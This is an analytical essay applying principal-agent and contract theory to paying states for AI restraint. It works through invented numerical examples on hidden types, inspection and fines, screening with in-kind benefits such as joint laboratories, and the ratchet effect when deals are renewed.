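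States can usually withdraw from a treaty that turns out badly for them, which makes separating types harder still. *Ex post participation constraint in a principal-agent model with adverse selection* studies agents who hide both their type and their effort and can leave the deal after they see the outcome. These agents face countervailing incentives, and the best contract never separates the types. The result comes from a particular model of effort and success, so it doesn't rule out menus for AI restraint, but it adds to the doubts that Gottlieb and Moreira raised about menus for agents whose actions the buyer can't observe.

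### When the buyer wants most from the states that charge most

In the examples so far, the buyer has cared only about the amount of restraint, not which state supplies it. If the buyer mainly wants restraint from strong states and can set only payments and shares of restraint, the gain from a deal can nearly vanish.

In the two-type example, full restraint costs a weak state 20 and a strong state 60, and one state in three is weak. A share q of a strong programme is still worth 100q − 40q² to the buyer, but suppose that a share q of a weak programme is now worth only 10q. That is less than the 20q it costs the weak state, so the buyer would rather buy nothing from weak states. A fully informed buyer would still pay each strong state 30 for half its programme, and would now gain an average of 6.67 across all states.

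If the buyer can't tell the types apart, weak states will also take the 30 meant for strong states, for a profit of 20. The buyer could instead pay weak states 20 to do nothing, but strong states would claim that money too, because their own offer only covers their costs. If the buyer raised the strong states' payment to 50 to stop this, weak states could make 40 by posing as strong. At any price, a weak state profits 20 more from the strong states' offer than a strong state does, so the rule from the last section applies, and the buyer can't get a strong state to give up a larger share than a weak one.

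The best the buyer can do is therefore to ask both types for the same share, at a price the strong state will accept. For a payment of 60q to everyone, its average gain is

⅓ × 10q + ⅔ × (100q − 40q²) − 60q = 10q − (80/3)q²

The buyer's average gain is highest when q is about 0.19 and the payment is 11.25. The buyer then gains 6.09 from each strong state and loses 9.38 on each weak one, for an average gain of 0.94, about a seventh of what it would gain with full knowledge. Restraint costs each weak state 3.75 but is worth only 1.88 to the buyer, so the two sides together lose from that part of the deal. The weak states collect all the rent, though the buyer would not pay for their restraint if it could identify them.

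The result is very sensitive to the number of weak states:

| Share of states that are weak | Restraint asked of everyone | Payment | Average gain | Average gain with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.43 | 25.8 | 6.67 | 9.00 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.34 | 20.6 | 3.78 | 8.00 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.19 | 11.3 | 0.94 | 6.67 |
| 4 in 9 or more | None | None | 0 | 5.56 or less |

Laffont and Martimort call this non-responsiveness, a term from a 1984 paper by Guesnerie and Laffont. It arises when, from one type to the next, the value of extra restraint to the buyer rises faster than its cost to the state. In the example, the cost rises by 40 from a weak state to a strong one, while the value of extra restraint rises by 90 for the first slice and still by 50 at half restraint. Laffont and Martimort's illustration is a supplier whose costs are low because its product is worse, so the buyer wants more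 from the expensive supplier. They conclude that when the conflict is this sharp, the buyer can't use anything the agent reveals about its type.

Signing states up before they know how strong their programmes will become would help less than it usually does. Normally, if the states did not mind risk, the buyer could then get efficient restraint from each type without paying any rent on average. Laffont and Martimort show that this remedy fails under non-responsiveness, because the contract must still give states a reason to choose honestly once they learn their type. Early signing also requires someone to hold a state to a deal that turns out badly for it.

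Whether non-responsiveness applies to AI depends partly on what the buyer fears. If only systems near the frontier could cause a catastrophe, and a weak state is many years from building one, its restraint is worth little and the problem is severe. If weak states could catch up by copying, or if the buyer fears misuse by many actors as much as a breakthrough by one, a weak programme is worth buying and the menu from the last section works again. The problem is probably mild for the two leaders, because the one behind trails by only some months and its restraint still has value. It would be much worse for an offer open to every state, because most states that accepted would have little that the buyer wants.

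Who collects the rent also depends on what the buyer asks for. A weak state can always take the strong state's offer if the terms are to give up half of its programme or never train a model above some cap, but it can't hand over 100 units of computing power if it owns 20. A buyer that pays only for chips, in lots larger than any weak state holds, can therefore deal with strong states alone and pay them no more than their reservation value. But a state that sold its chips would keep its researchers and unpublished methods, and it could buy more chips later. If the buyer wants those given up too, it has to pay for promises, which weak states can also make. To keep weak states away, it would then need a further term that they find harder to accept than strong states do, such as intrusive inspection.

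## Can inspection or the kind of benefit keep bluffers out?

Intrusive inspection helps keep out weak states posing as strong ones only if inspectors can tell the two types apart and the buyer then treats a state that lied worse than one that told the truth. If inspection were only a burden, it would drive away the strong states, which have more secrets to protect, and leave the bluffers.

In the two-type example, the offers of 20 for full restraint and 30 for half failed because weak states took the 30 to give up something worth 10 to them. The best menu without inspection earns the buyer 15 per state, 5 less than if the buyer knew each state's type. Inspection is worthwhile if it recovers more of that 5 than it costs.

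### Whom to inspect

Economists use the term costly state verification when one party knows a fact and the other can learn it only by paying to check. ("State" here means the state of affairs, not a country.) The standard model comes from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In it, one party's income is random and only that party sees it. Before the income arrives, the two parties agree how much it will hand over at each level of income, and at which levels the other party will check.

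Two conditions keep the informed party honest. First, it must pay the same amount at every income that goes unchecked, because otherwise it would claim whichever unchecked income had the smallest payment. Second, it must pay less than that amount when it is checked, even counting the cost of the check, or it would never ask for one. Townsend shows that the best such contract checks only low incomes. The contract closely resembles an ordinary bond, where the borrower pays a fixed sum and outsiders examine the books only if the borrower declares bankruptcy.

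A buyer of restraint needs to check only the claim that earns a state better terms. In the example, no state gains by posing as weak, so the buyer needs to inspect only the states that take the 30, not those that accept 20 for their whole programme. If it inspects every state that takes the 30 and each visit costs it 6, the average cost is 4 per state, since two states in three are strong. That leaves the buyer with an average of 16 per state, slightly more than it earns from the menu. If a visit costs more than 7.5, the menu is better.

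But the buyer doesn't have to inspect all of them. Townsend found that random checks can leave both parties better off than a fixed rule about when to check, and he called this a major criticism of his own fixed scheme.

### The chance of a visit and the size of the penalty

Suppose states that take the payment of 30 first give up half their programmes, and the buyer then visits a randomly chosen fraction p of them. A bluffer has already lost 10 and keeps the 30 only if the buyer doesn't visit. Bluffing stops being profitable when 30 × (1 − p) is no more than 10, so the buyer has to visit at least two in three.

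If a caught bluffer also pays a fine of 30, its expected profit is 20 − 60p, so a one-in-three chance of a visit is enough to deter it. In general, the chance of a visit must be at least the profit from an undetected bluff divided by the bluffer's total loss when caught, or 20/(30 + fine).

| Fine on a bluffer, besides the lost payment | Chance of a visit needed | Highest cost per visit at which inspection beats the menu |
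|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 11.25 |
| 30 | 33% | 22.5 |
| 70 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 170 | 10% | 75 |

In theory, a very large fine would let the buyer inspect very rarely. But no court can make a government pay a fine, so the buyer would probably have to collect it in advance, as a deposit that a state gets back unless an inspector finds that it lied. A strong state would hesitate to leave a deposit of 170 with a rival in order to earn 30.

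The buyer does better to send inspectors after a state has begun its restraint, provided the state can't quickly undo it. If they visit before the state has given anything up, a bluffer that is caught but not fined loses nothing, so bluffing is profitable unless a visit is certain. With a fine of 30, the chance of a visit must be at least 40 per cent to deter bluffing, compared with 33 per cent if the visit comes later.

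Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out efficient random audits for a principal who wants to extract money from someone of unknown wealth, using only monetary incentives and never making a net payment to that person. People who claim more wealth pay more before any audit and are less likely to be audited, and anyone audited may get some money back. Mookherjee and Png (1989) also studied random audits. A buyer of restraint pays money out instead of collecting it, so these results apply only by analogy, but the idea of a refund is useful to a buyer that can't impose fines.

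For instance, the buyer could pay 15 to every state that takes the strong states' offer, and another 45 to any that an inspector visits and finds strong. If the inspector visits one in three of these states, a strong state can expect 15 + 15 = 30, which covers its cost. A bluffer keeps the 15 two times in three, so it can expect 10, which is only what it gave up. The bonus works as well as a fine of 30. But two-thirds of the strong states receive 15 for something worth 30 to them, which few governments could defend at home. Rarer visits make this worse. If the inspector visited only one state in ten, the bonus would have to be about 189, and a buyer that owes 189 whenever a state is found strong has a motive to find fault.

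### What a visit reveals besides the truth

The analysis so far has assumed that inspections place no burden on an honest state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the inspectors' budget usually negligible compared with the costs of arming or war. They argue that the real burden is what else inspectors see while checking what they came to check.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. The first state decides how open to be to monitoring. More openness makes the other side more likely to notice a violation, but it also reveals information that would help that side in a war or an arms race. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. If openness reveals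 nothing of military use, some deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring never needs to be perfect.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three episodes:

- Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.
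- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They reached no limits on armies or air forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain refused these partly because they would have shown France how few military supplies it had, what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".
- In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, and then concluded that it couldn't accept the same treatment itself. The treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower terms, including a sensor at one factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

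These inspections checked whether a state was keeping a promise, whereas the buyer wants to check whether a state described itself truthfully when it signed. Both checks require similar access and have similar costs.

Suppose that each visit costs a strong state 12 in exposed secrets and a weak state nothing (both invented). A strong state will sign only if the payment covers 30 plus 12 times the chance of a visit. But bluffers also collect the higher payment, so visits have to become more frequent, which raises the payment again. With a fine of 30, the two requirements are

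payment = 30 + 12p

payment × (1 − p) − 30p = 10

They meet at a 38 per cent chance of a visit and a payment of 34.6. The buyer's average gain before paying any inspectors falls from 20 to 17.0, still above the menu's 15. If a visit cost a strong state more than about 18, the buyer would do better with the menu and no inspectors. If a device like the missile sensor cut that cost from 12 to 3, the payment would fall to 31.0.

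The Iraqi case also shows why a buyer shouldn't treat a refusal as an admission of bluffing. A strong state that refuses because it fears for its secrets looks the same from outside as a weak state that refuses because it fears being found out.

Britain's case suggests the opposite, because a state may also want to keep its weakness secret. If being exposed as a weak AI power damaged a bluffer's standing with its allies by the equivalent of 30, that would deter it as effectively as a fine of 30, and the buyer wouldn't need to collect anything. However, accepting the offer for weak states reveals the same secret, so a state that cares enough about its reputation might refuse both offers.

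### Where AI falls among military technologies

Whether visits to AI programmes would expose secrets worth 3 or 30 depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see.

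They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since about 1970. They found almost no arms control agreements there, and the one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, had major verification problems. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, but the technology is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. States could accept inspectors in their nuclear plants because an inspector there learns little about their tanks or factories.

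By these two measures, frontier AI seems to belong in the dead zone. The same chips can train a model for a bank or an army, and a large data centre may serve many customers at once. An agreement could limit all large training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, so that inspectors don't need to know what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, to avoid having to inspect for tanks. That would have badly hurt the civilian economy, and a cap on all large training runs might too. A broad cap also does nothing about integration, since an inspector in the data centre might still see other customers' work.

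Technologies that are hard to inspect can become easier to inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets themselves. The Soviet Union had begun to keep its missiles in silos, while its space launchers grew larger and flew from well-known sites, so the two became easy to tell apart. If the satellites mattered most, a state paying for AI restraint should invest in detection. If the changes in the rockets mattered more, it would do better to press for frontier training to take place in separate, purpose-built facilities, where inspectors would see little besides that training.

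### What an inspector could establish

When a state takes the offer meant for strong states, inspectors have to find out whether its programme is strong. This is easier than proving that a state has nothing hidden, because a strong state can volunteer its data centres, training records and models as evidence, while a weak state would have to fake them.

Some of that evidence is easy to fake. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report, that most of the world can use freely downloadable models close to the frontier. A weak state could present a modified copy of one as its own work, so a high test score would show that the state has a capable model but not that it could build the next one. Inspectors would also need to see how the state trained the model. Even companies that publish their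 models rarely release this information in full, and it is what a strong state would most want to protect.

Chips are harder to fake, and inspectors with access to a data centre could count them. But Dennis and colleagues point out that computing power has limited use without skilled researchers, data and training methods, so a large stock of chips doesn't prove that a programme is strong. For a state that rents its computing power, they suggest that cloud providers could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. They also discuss controls built into the chips, which might one day report a single fact, as the missile sensor did, but say that these need substantial further research.

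Inspectors can refute a false claim about a programme's size but not one about its value to the state, which depends partly on what the state's leaders expect of AI. In the example, larger programmes are also more valuable, but a buyer relying on inspection would be assuming that this holds in reality.

Inspectors' mistakes make bluffing more expensive to deter. If inspectors recognise only half of the bluffers they visit, and a caught bluffer only loses its payment, even visiting every state won't deter bluffing, because a weak state can still expect 15 for giving up something worth 10. With a fine of 30 as well, the buyer has to visit two in three states, rather than the one in three that would be enough if inspectors caught every bluffer. If they do catch every bluffer but wrongly condemn one in ten of the honest states they visit, strong states will want compensation for the risk. Leaving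 secrets aside, the payment rises from 30 to 32.2 and the chance of a visit rises to 36 per cent. Townsend assumed that a check always reveals the truth, which may be reasonable for a firm's accounts but is hard to believe of an AI programme.

### An inspector who expects honesty

The scheme also gives the buyer a reason to cancel the visits once the states have signed, and better inspectors wouldn't fix that. If the scheme works, no weak state bluffs, so every state that takes the 30 is strong. Visits then cost money and expose secrets without finding anything, and both the buyer and the honest states would prefer to drop them. Weak states can foresee this, and if they expect no visits they will bluff. Khalil's *Auditing without Commitment* (1997) studies a principal that, like this buyer, can't commit in advance to carrying out its audits.

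Without such a commitment, the buyer keeps inspecting only if it finds enough bluffers to make the visits worthwhile. Suppose a visit costs the buyer 5 and reveals no secrets, and the fine is 30. Catching a bluffer saves the payment of 30 and brings in the fine, so a visit covers its cost if at least one in twelve of the states that took the offer is lying. With one weak state for every two strong ones, that share is reached when about 18 per cent of weak states bluff. The buyer still visits one state in three, which leaves weak states indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Its average gain is 18.2, compared with 18.9 if it could commit to its visits.

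The buyer's gain depends on who receives the fine. If the fine goes to an international fund, catching a bluffer saves the buyer only 30. Inspection is then worthwhile only if bluffing is more common, so 40 per cent of weak states end up lying. The buyer's gain falls to 16.0, only slightly more than under the menu.

The obvious remedy is to have the inspections done by someone who doesn't share the buyer's wish to save money. An agency with a fixed budget could choose which states to inspect at random, regardless of what anyone expects it to find. One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants in states that have promised not to build bombs. A neutral agency would also have less reason to condemn an honest state, and it could report only its verdict and keep everything else it saw secret. Coe and Vaynman write that such a monitor would, in principle, entirely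 remove the conflict between transparency and security. But both sides have to trust that it is impartial and that nobody has infiltrated it, and the UN inspectors in Iraq did not meet that condition.

### Benefits that only one type wants

If inspection is too costly or unreliable, the buyer can change what it pays with. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, wrote about welfare programmes, where a government can't always identify the people in need. If it gives help in a form that people in need value more than others do, those who don't need it have less reason to apply. Cash doesn't have this effect, because everybody values it.

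Suppose the buyer wants full restraint from everyone and offers a choice between 20 in cash and a place in a joint AI laboratory. The place is worth 62 to a strong state, which has researchers to send, and 15 to a weak state, which has few. (These figures are invented, like the rest.)

| | Cost of full restraint | Net result of taking cash of 20 | Net result of taking the laboratory place |
|---|---|---|---|
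| Weak state | 20 | 0 | −5 |
| Strong state | 60 | −40 | 2 |

Weak states take the cash and strong states take the place, so the buyer needs no inspectors to tell them apart. No weak state collects an information rent. The buyer also gets full restraint from the strong states, which it couldn't afford with money alone.

The result depends on what the place costs the buyer. If it costs 30, the buyer gains 40 from a weak state and 30 from a strong one, for an average of 33.3. That is more than the 20 it could earn by paying cash if it knew every state's type, because the place is worth about twice as much to a strong state as it costs to provide. If the place costs 50, the average falls to 20, and if it costs more than 57.5, the buyer would do better with the ordinary menu. The buyer therefore needs a benefit that both sorts states and costs less to supply than it is worth to the recipient.

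Screening also depends on two conditions that could easily fail. First, states must be unable to trade the benefit. If a weak state could accept the laboratory place and let an ally fill it in return for 40, it would make a profit of 20, and weak states would again have a reason to bluff. Second, a strong state must believe that the benefit will last, since it would be giving up a programme it might not be able to rebuild. In the example it gains only 2 from the deal, so it will refuse if it thinks there is more than about a 3 per cent chance that the buyer will later shut it out. The buyer could add 5 in cash to the place without attracting weak states, and a strong state would then accept a risk of up to 11 per cent.

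That still requires a lot of trust. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could break their promises to share benefits and leave recipients more dependent than before. They also note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid.

### Which benefits could sort states

Dennis and colleagues divide the benefits states or companies could share into three groups: resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and a share of the money AI earns. They don't propose sorting states by type with these benefits, but their account of who could use each one gives some idea of which ones would do that. The table draws on that account and adds the joint laboratory, which comes from other proposals. The table's judgements are untested inferences.

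| Benefit | Who would probably value it most | Effect on the capability the buyer wants to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Everyone | Indirect, since it can buy chips |
| Computing power through the cloud | States with skilled researchers | Adds to it, unless the provider controls the use |
| Training methods and data | States with researchers and chips | Adds to it permanently |
| Access to finished models on the buyer's servers | States without good models of their own | Small, and the buyer can cut it off |
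| Place in a joint laboratory | States with skilled researchers | Adds to the laboratory's capability, under shared control |

Cash is the worst benefit for keeping bluffers out. Dennis and colleagues observe that recipients may prefer money to other benefits of equal value because they can spend it on anything, and this flexibility also attracts bluffers. The benefits that best keep them out are those a state can use only if it already has strong researchers, but these are mostly ingredients of frontier AI. A buyer that offered training methods in exchange for restraint would give the strongest programmes the means to restart at a higher level.

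Sharing technology could also encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which it narrows the gap between the leader and a laggard, so the laggard competes when it would otherwise have stayed out. They suggest monitoring what recipients do with shared technology, but a buyer that chose to share technology in the hope of avoiding inspections would then need them anyway.

Access to finished models, by contrast, suits weak states better than strong ones. A strong state with its own models would give up a lot and gain little, so access won't persuade it to stop. It would also have to trust its rival to keep the service running. But access may be a cheap way to pay weak states. In the best cash menu, the buyer pays them 30 for full restraint, of which 10 is information rent. Suppose that access is worth 10 to a weak state and costs the buyer 1, which is plausible if copying a model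 costs almost nothing, as the Institute for Law & AI argued. The buyer can then offer 20 in cash plus access. Weak states still have no reason to bluff, strong states still prefer their own offer, and the buyer's average gain rises from 15 to 18. This works only where people can use the service, and Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access.

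Sharing benefits also differs from sharing power, and the difference matters most for strong states. Medicines, money or supervised access to a model can make a country richer without much changing its power relative to the paying state, whereas unsupervised access to the best models or a vote on what the leading programme builds next does change it. The distinction is blurry because enough money also buys power. Still, a strong state that gives up its own programme loses power and may not accept wealth as a substitute, especially if the paying state's lead could grow large enough to let it break its promises without consequence.

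A joint laboratory is a borderline case. If its members decide together what it builds, it gives a strong state some control over frontier AI in exchange for the control that state gave up. It would suit a buyer that fears a race between rival programmes, because it merges them. It would not suit a buyer that wants nobody to build more capable systems, as Scher and colleagues do, because the laboratory would itself be a frontier programme, staffed with the best researchers from the states that had agreed to stop. That buyer could offer a laboratory limited to safety research or less capable systems, but a strong state might then value a place in it at much less than 62.

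## What happens when the deal has to be renewed?

Whatever the buyer pays with, it learns about states from the offers they choose, and it can use this in the next negotiation. A weak state that takes the weak states' offer has shown that it would give up its programme for 20, so at renewal the buyer has no reason to pay it more. A weak state that expects this will want a higher payment for revealing its type, or will pose as strong. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

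### From Soviet planning to a theory

The idea comes from studies of Soviet industry. Bhaskar describes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* how planners raised a factory's targets for later years if it met or beat its plan, which gave the manager a reason to produce less now. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) called the use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". He worked out how an enterprise would weigh a bigger reward today against harder targets later.

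Weitzman took the planner's rule for revising targets as given. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) instead models a planner that makes no promise about next year and sets each year's terms using whatever it has learned. The factory is either productive or unproductive, and only the factory knows which. A productive factory can pass as unproductive by producing as little as an unproductive one would. It gives up some bonus this year, but next year the planner offers terms that leave it a profit.

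If hiding costs little compared with next year's profit, all productive factories hide, and if it costs a lot, none do. In between, only some hide, so the planner can't tell whether a factory with low output is unproductive or hiding. When next year counts as much as this one, the best bonus for a one-off deal never gets all productive factories to reveal themselves. If hiding also becomes more costly as the bonus rises, the planner should set the first year's bonus at least as high as in a one-off deal, and often higher.

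A weak state is in the position of the productive factory. It can supply restraint cheaply and would rather the buyer didn't know.

### Two deals in a row

This example uses invented figures and allows only full restraint or none. Full restraint is worth 100 a year to the buyer, whichever state supplies it, and costs a weak state 20 and a strong state 60. Two states in three are weak, rather than one in three as before. The buyer makes one deal now and another later, and d is the weight of the later deal relative to the first. It is below 1 if the parties care less about the future, and above 1 if the later deal lasts longer or matters more.

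If there were only one deal, the buyer would offer 20. It would gain 80 from each weak state, or an average of 53.3 across all states, compared with 40 if it offered 60 to everybody.

With a second deal to come, 20 is no longer enough. If only strong states refused it, the buyer would offer every refuser 60 the next time, since their restraint is still worth 100. A weak state could then refuse too and make a profit of 40 later, which is worth 40d now. It reveals itself only if the first payment covers its cost and this lost profit:

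first payment = 20 + 40d

At d = 0.5 the payment is 40. Weak states accept it and strong states refuse because restraint would cost them 60, so the buyer learns every state's type. The table compares this plan with two others, counting the second deal at half weight.

| What the buyer does | Who stops first | Who stops later | Average gain, first deal | Average gain, second deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
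| Promises to offer only 20 both times, and keeps the promise | Weak | Weak | 53.3 | 53.3 | 80 |
| Offers 40, then pays each state its reservation value | Weak | Both | 40 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Offers 60 to everyone, then 20 | Both | Weak | 40 | 53.3 | 66.7 |

The buyer loses 6.7 because it can't commit to ignoring what it learns. But without that commitment it buys out every strong state in the second deal, whereas a buyer that keeps its promise never stops a strong programme. A buyer that mainly fears strong programmes might therefore prefer not to commit, even though it earns less.

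At d = 1 the first payment reaches 60, which also covers a strong state's cost. A strong state can then take the money, reject the buyer's next offer of 20, and restart its programme without a loss. When d is above 1, it profits from doing this. At d = 1.5, for example, the first payment would have to be 80, and a strong state would gain 20 by signing and then leaving. Every state accepts, so the buyer can no longer learn anything from acceptance.

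The example assumes a strong state can restart without loss. If a year's pause cost it a further 20 in lost staff and lost ground, it would not be tempted to sign and then leave unless d exceeded 1.5. A buyer that worries about this should ask for restraints that are slow to reverse, though a strong state would charge more for them.

### Why many types make it worse

With two types, some payments are large enough for a weak state to accept but small enough for a strong state to turn down. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, showed that no such payments exist when types lie along a continuous range. They studied a regulator and a firm that deal with each other over two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, the regulator sees only the firm's costs, and the firm may quit at any time. No terms the regulator offers in the first period can lead every type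 of firm to reveal how efficient it is.

Their argument also applies to restraint. Suppose the first deal revealed every state's cost exactly, and a state with cost θ claimed a slightly higher cost, θ + ε. If the later deal covers its whole programme, the buyer will then overpay it by ε, which is worth εd now. To deter this, the first deal must leave the state at least εd worse off for exaggerating. But if overstating its cost by a tiny amount loses the state εd, understating it by the same amount gains it about εd. The state keeps that gain because it can refuse the next offer if it is too low. Terms that deter exaggeration therefore reward understatement, however little weight the future has.

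The damage is greatest when types differ little. Laffont and Tirole found that when the range of types is narrow, a regulator that wants a simple scheme should set one cost target for everyone in the first period, even though it would separate every type in a one-off deal. If the firm's burden of effort rises with the square of its effort, a simple scheme can still sort firms into groups, but the groups' cost targets must be a minimum distance apart, and that distance grows the more the future matters. A buyer that expects to renegotiate should therefore publish fewer offers than the best one-off menu would contain, and space them further apart. If it deals only with a few leading powers whose programmes resemble each other, a single offer may be best.

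### What a long contract can fix

The obvious remedy is one long deal instead of two short ones. Laffont and Tirole note that a regulator able to commit itself at the start would offer the best one-off scheme twice. The hard part is that it would have to ignore what it had learned in between.

In the two-type menu from earlier, strong states identify themselves by selling a quarter of their programmes. The buyer and the strong states would then both gain from trading another quarter, so they will want to reopen the contract. But a weak state that foresees this can pose as strong and collect 30 for half its programme. The buyer is then no better off than if it had offered to buy half of strong states' programmes from the start, and its average gain falls from 15 to 13.3.

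Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, observe that courts seldom interfere when both parties agree to replace a contract, and that this freedom can considerably reduce what the parties gain at the outset. Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, credit Dewatripont with showing that the best long-term contract under hidden information is generally one the parties will later want to change.

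In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Hart and Tirole (1987) compared a series of short contracts with a long contract that the parties can't promise not to renegotiate. They found that the best long contract of this kind closely resembles the outcome for a monopolist who sells a durable good and can't commit to its price. Once the keenest customers have bought, the monopolist wants to cut the price for the rest, so keen customers wait for the cut. Similarly, a buyer of restraint wants to raise its offer to the states that held out, so weak states hold out too.

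A long contract still achieves something, even if the parties can change it by agreement. In the invented two-deal case, the buyer can spread the weak state's reward over both deals by paying it the same amount each time:

payment each time = 20 + 40d/(1 + d)

This comes to 33.3 at d = 0.5, 40 at d = 1 and 52 at d = 4. It never reaches 60, so a strong state never gains by signing and leaving, and the types separate however much the future counts. The weak state won't agree to a lower payment later, so renegotiation by consent doesn't threaten the arrangement. The buyer pays as much in total as it would with the single large first payment, but no longer attracts strong states. The arrangement works only if the buyer keeps paying, for example, 40 to a state it knows would accept 20.

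A weaker promise might also help. Laffont and Tirole describe a model by Baron and Besanko (1987) in which the regulator promises only to treat the firm fairly in the second period and can separate the types in the first period.

### What states can promise

No court can hold a government to a long contract, and governments change. Laffont and Tirole assume that the regulator can't commit, on the grounds that "the current administration cannot bind future ones".

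States sometimes leave treaties that have no end date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, limited defences against long-range missiles indefinitely, but let either side leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, and President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and rogue states. Finke surveyed this treaty and several others to see how an AI agreement might end. None of them sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty, and most of their exit provisions concern how one state may leave. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined, and gave notice of withdrawal again four years later.

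Finke recommends that an agreement to limit frontier AI run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, and that a state be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on construction times. If a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the leaders and began building a data centre, the members would need time to respond, and the fastest such build to date took about four months. Among 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites, about seven in ten had a longer notice period.

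For a buyer using a menu, a short notice period can turn a long contract into a series of short ones. If the buyer could reopen its prices every four months, a weak state that revealed itself at the start of a five-year agreement would give up its rent for the remaining 56 months. That makes d about 14 before discounting, far beyond the point where a single large payment can separate the types. The restriction to extraordinary circumstances helps only if the members agree on what counts as extraordinary. Finke notes that many states still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

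The buyer could make its promise more credible by depositing the money early with a body that neither side controls. At d = 1 in the example, it would deposit the second payment of 40 for each weak state, and the body would release the money if the state was still complying. A later government would then save nothing by deciding that 20 was enough. The deposit would also have to be beyond the reach of the buyer's own courts and sanctions, which a rival power might find hard to believe.

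### Learning less on purpose

A buyer that can't commit to ignoring what it learns from the first deal can choose a first deal that reveals nothing about the types. In the table's last row, the buyer pays everyone 60 in the first deal, so it still can't tell the types apart when it offers 20 in the second. This earns less than separating the types at d = 0.5, the same at d = 1, and more when d is above 1. At d = 2, it earns 146.7, compared with 133.3 from separating the types with a long contract. A buyer that could commit to offering only 20 would earn 160.

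Under the ignorant buyer's plan, however, strong states stop in the first deal and restart in the second, which at d = 2 is the longer or more important one. A buyer that fears strong programmes should not follow this plan to save money. It could keep paying 60 to everyone, which earns 120 and keeps all the programmes stopped.

A neutral agency could also keep the buyer from learning what each state declared. It would hold the declarations, calculate each payment and pay it from a common fund, so that the buyer saw only the total bill. With few states in the agreement, though, the buyer could probably work out each state's declaration and payment from the total.

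### Competition, and the evidence for the effect

Competition among payers might protect a state that reveals its type. An employer that discovers a worker's ability can raise the worker's target only if the worker has no better alternative. Laffont and Tirole contrast their model with one by Holmström in which rival employers bid for the worker, who therefore tries to show ability instead of hiding it.

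Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested this in the laboratory, in a setting where firms may respond to high output by demanding more of it or cutting pay. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition, but almost disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. This is the best evidence here that people hide ability to get better terms later, and that competition largely prevents it. But the experiment was about employment, where a worker can change employers.

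It would be harder to get buyers to compete for restraint. When one of two coalitions pays a state to stop, the other gets most of the benefit free, so neither has much reason to outbid the other. If they did compete for a weak state, each could bid above 20 in the second deal, and the state would lose less by revealing its type. Competition among sellers looks more promising. If the buyer had money for only half of the weak states, one that held out for 60 might lose its place to another that took 20. That wouldn't work for strong states, because there are few of them and the buyer needs each one.

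Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive. Statistical studies have looked for the same behaviour among managers whose targets depend on past results. But Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used a dynamic model to show that earlier tests can find a ratchet effect where there is none, and they propose a better test. Until researchers have applied such tests widely, the laboratory evidence that the effect exists is more reliable than field estimates of its size.

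### When types change between deals

The ratchet effect depends on a state's type in one deal predicting its type in the next. If a state's position were drawn afresh before each deal, the payer couldn't use its first choice to predict its position in the second, and a weak state would reveal itself for a payment of 20.

A buyer that could fully commit to a long-term contract would then do better still. Laffont and Tirole summarise a result by Baron and Besanko (1984) for this case. If the firm's private information is new each period, the best contract is fully efficient from the second period on, and all the distortion falls in the first. The firm can't demand extra payment for information it hasn't yet learned, just as a state can't if it signs before it knows its type. If the private information never changes, the best contract repeats the best one-period contract.

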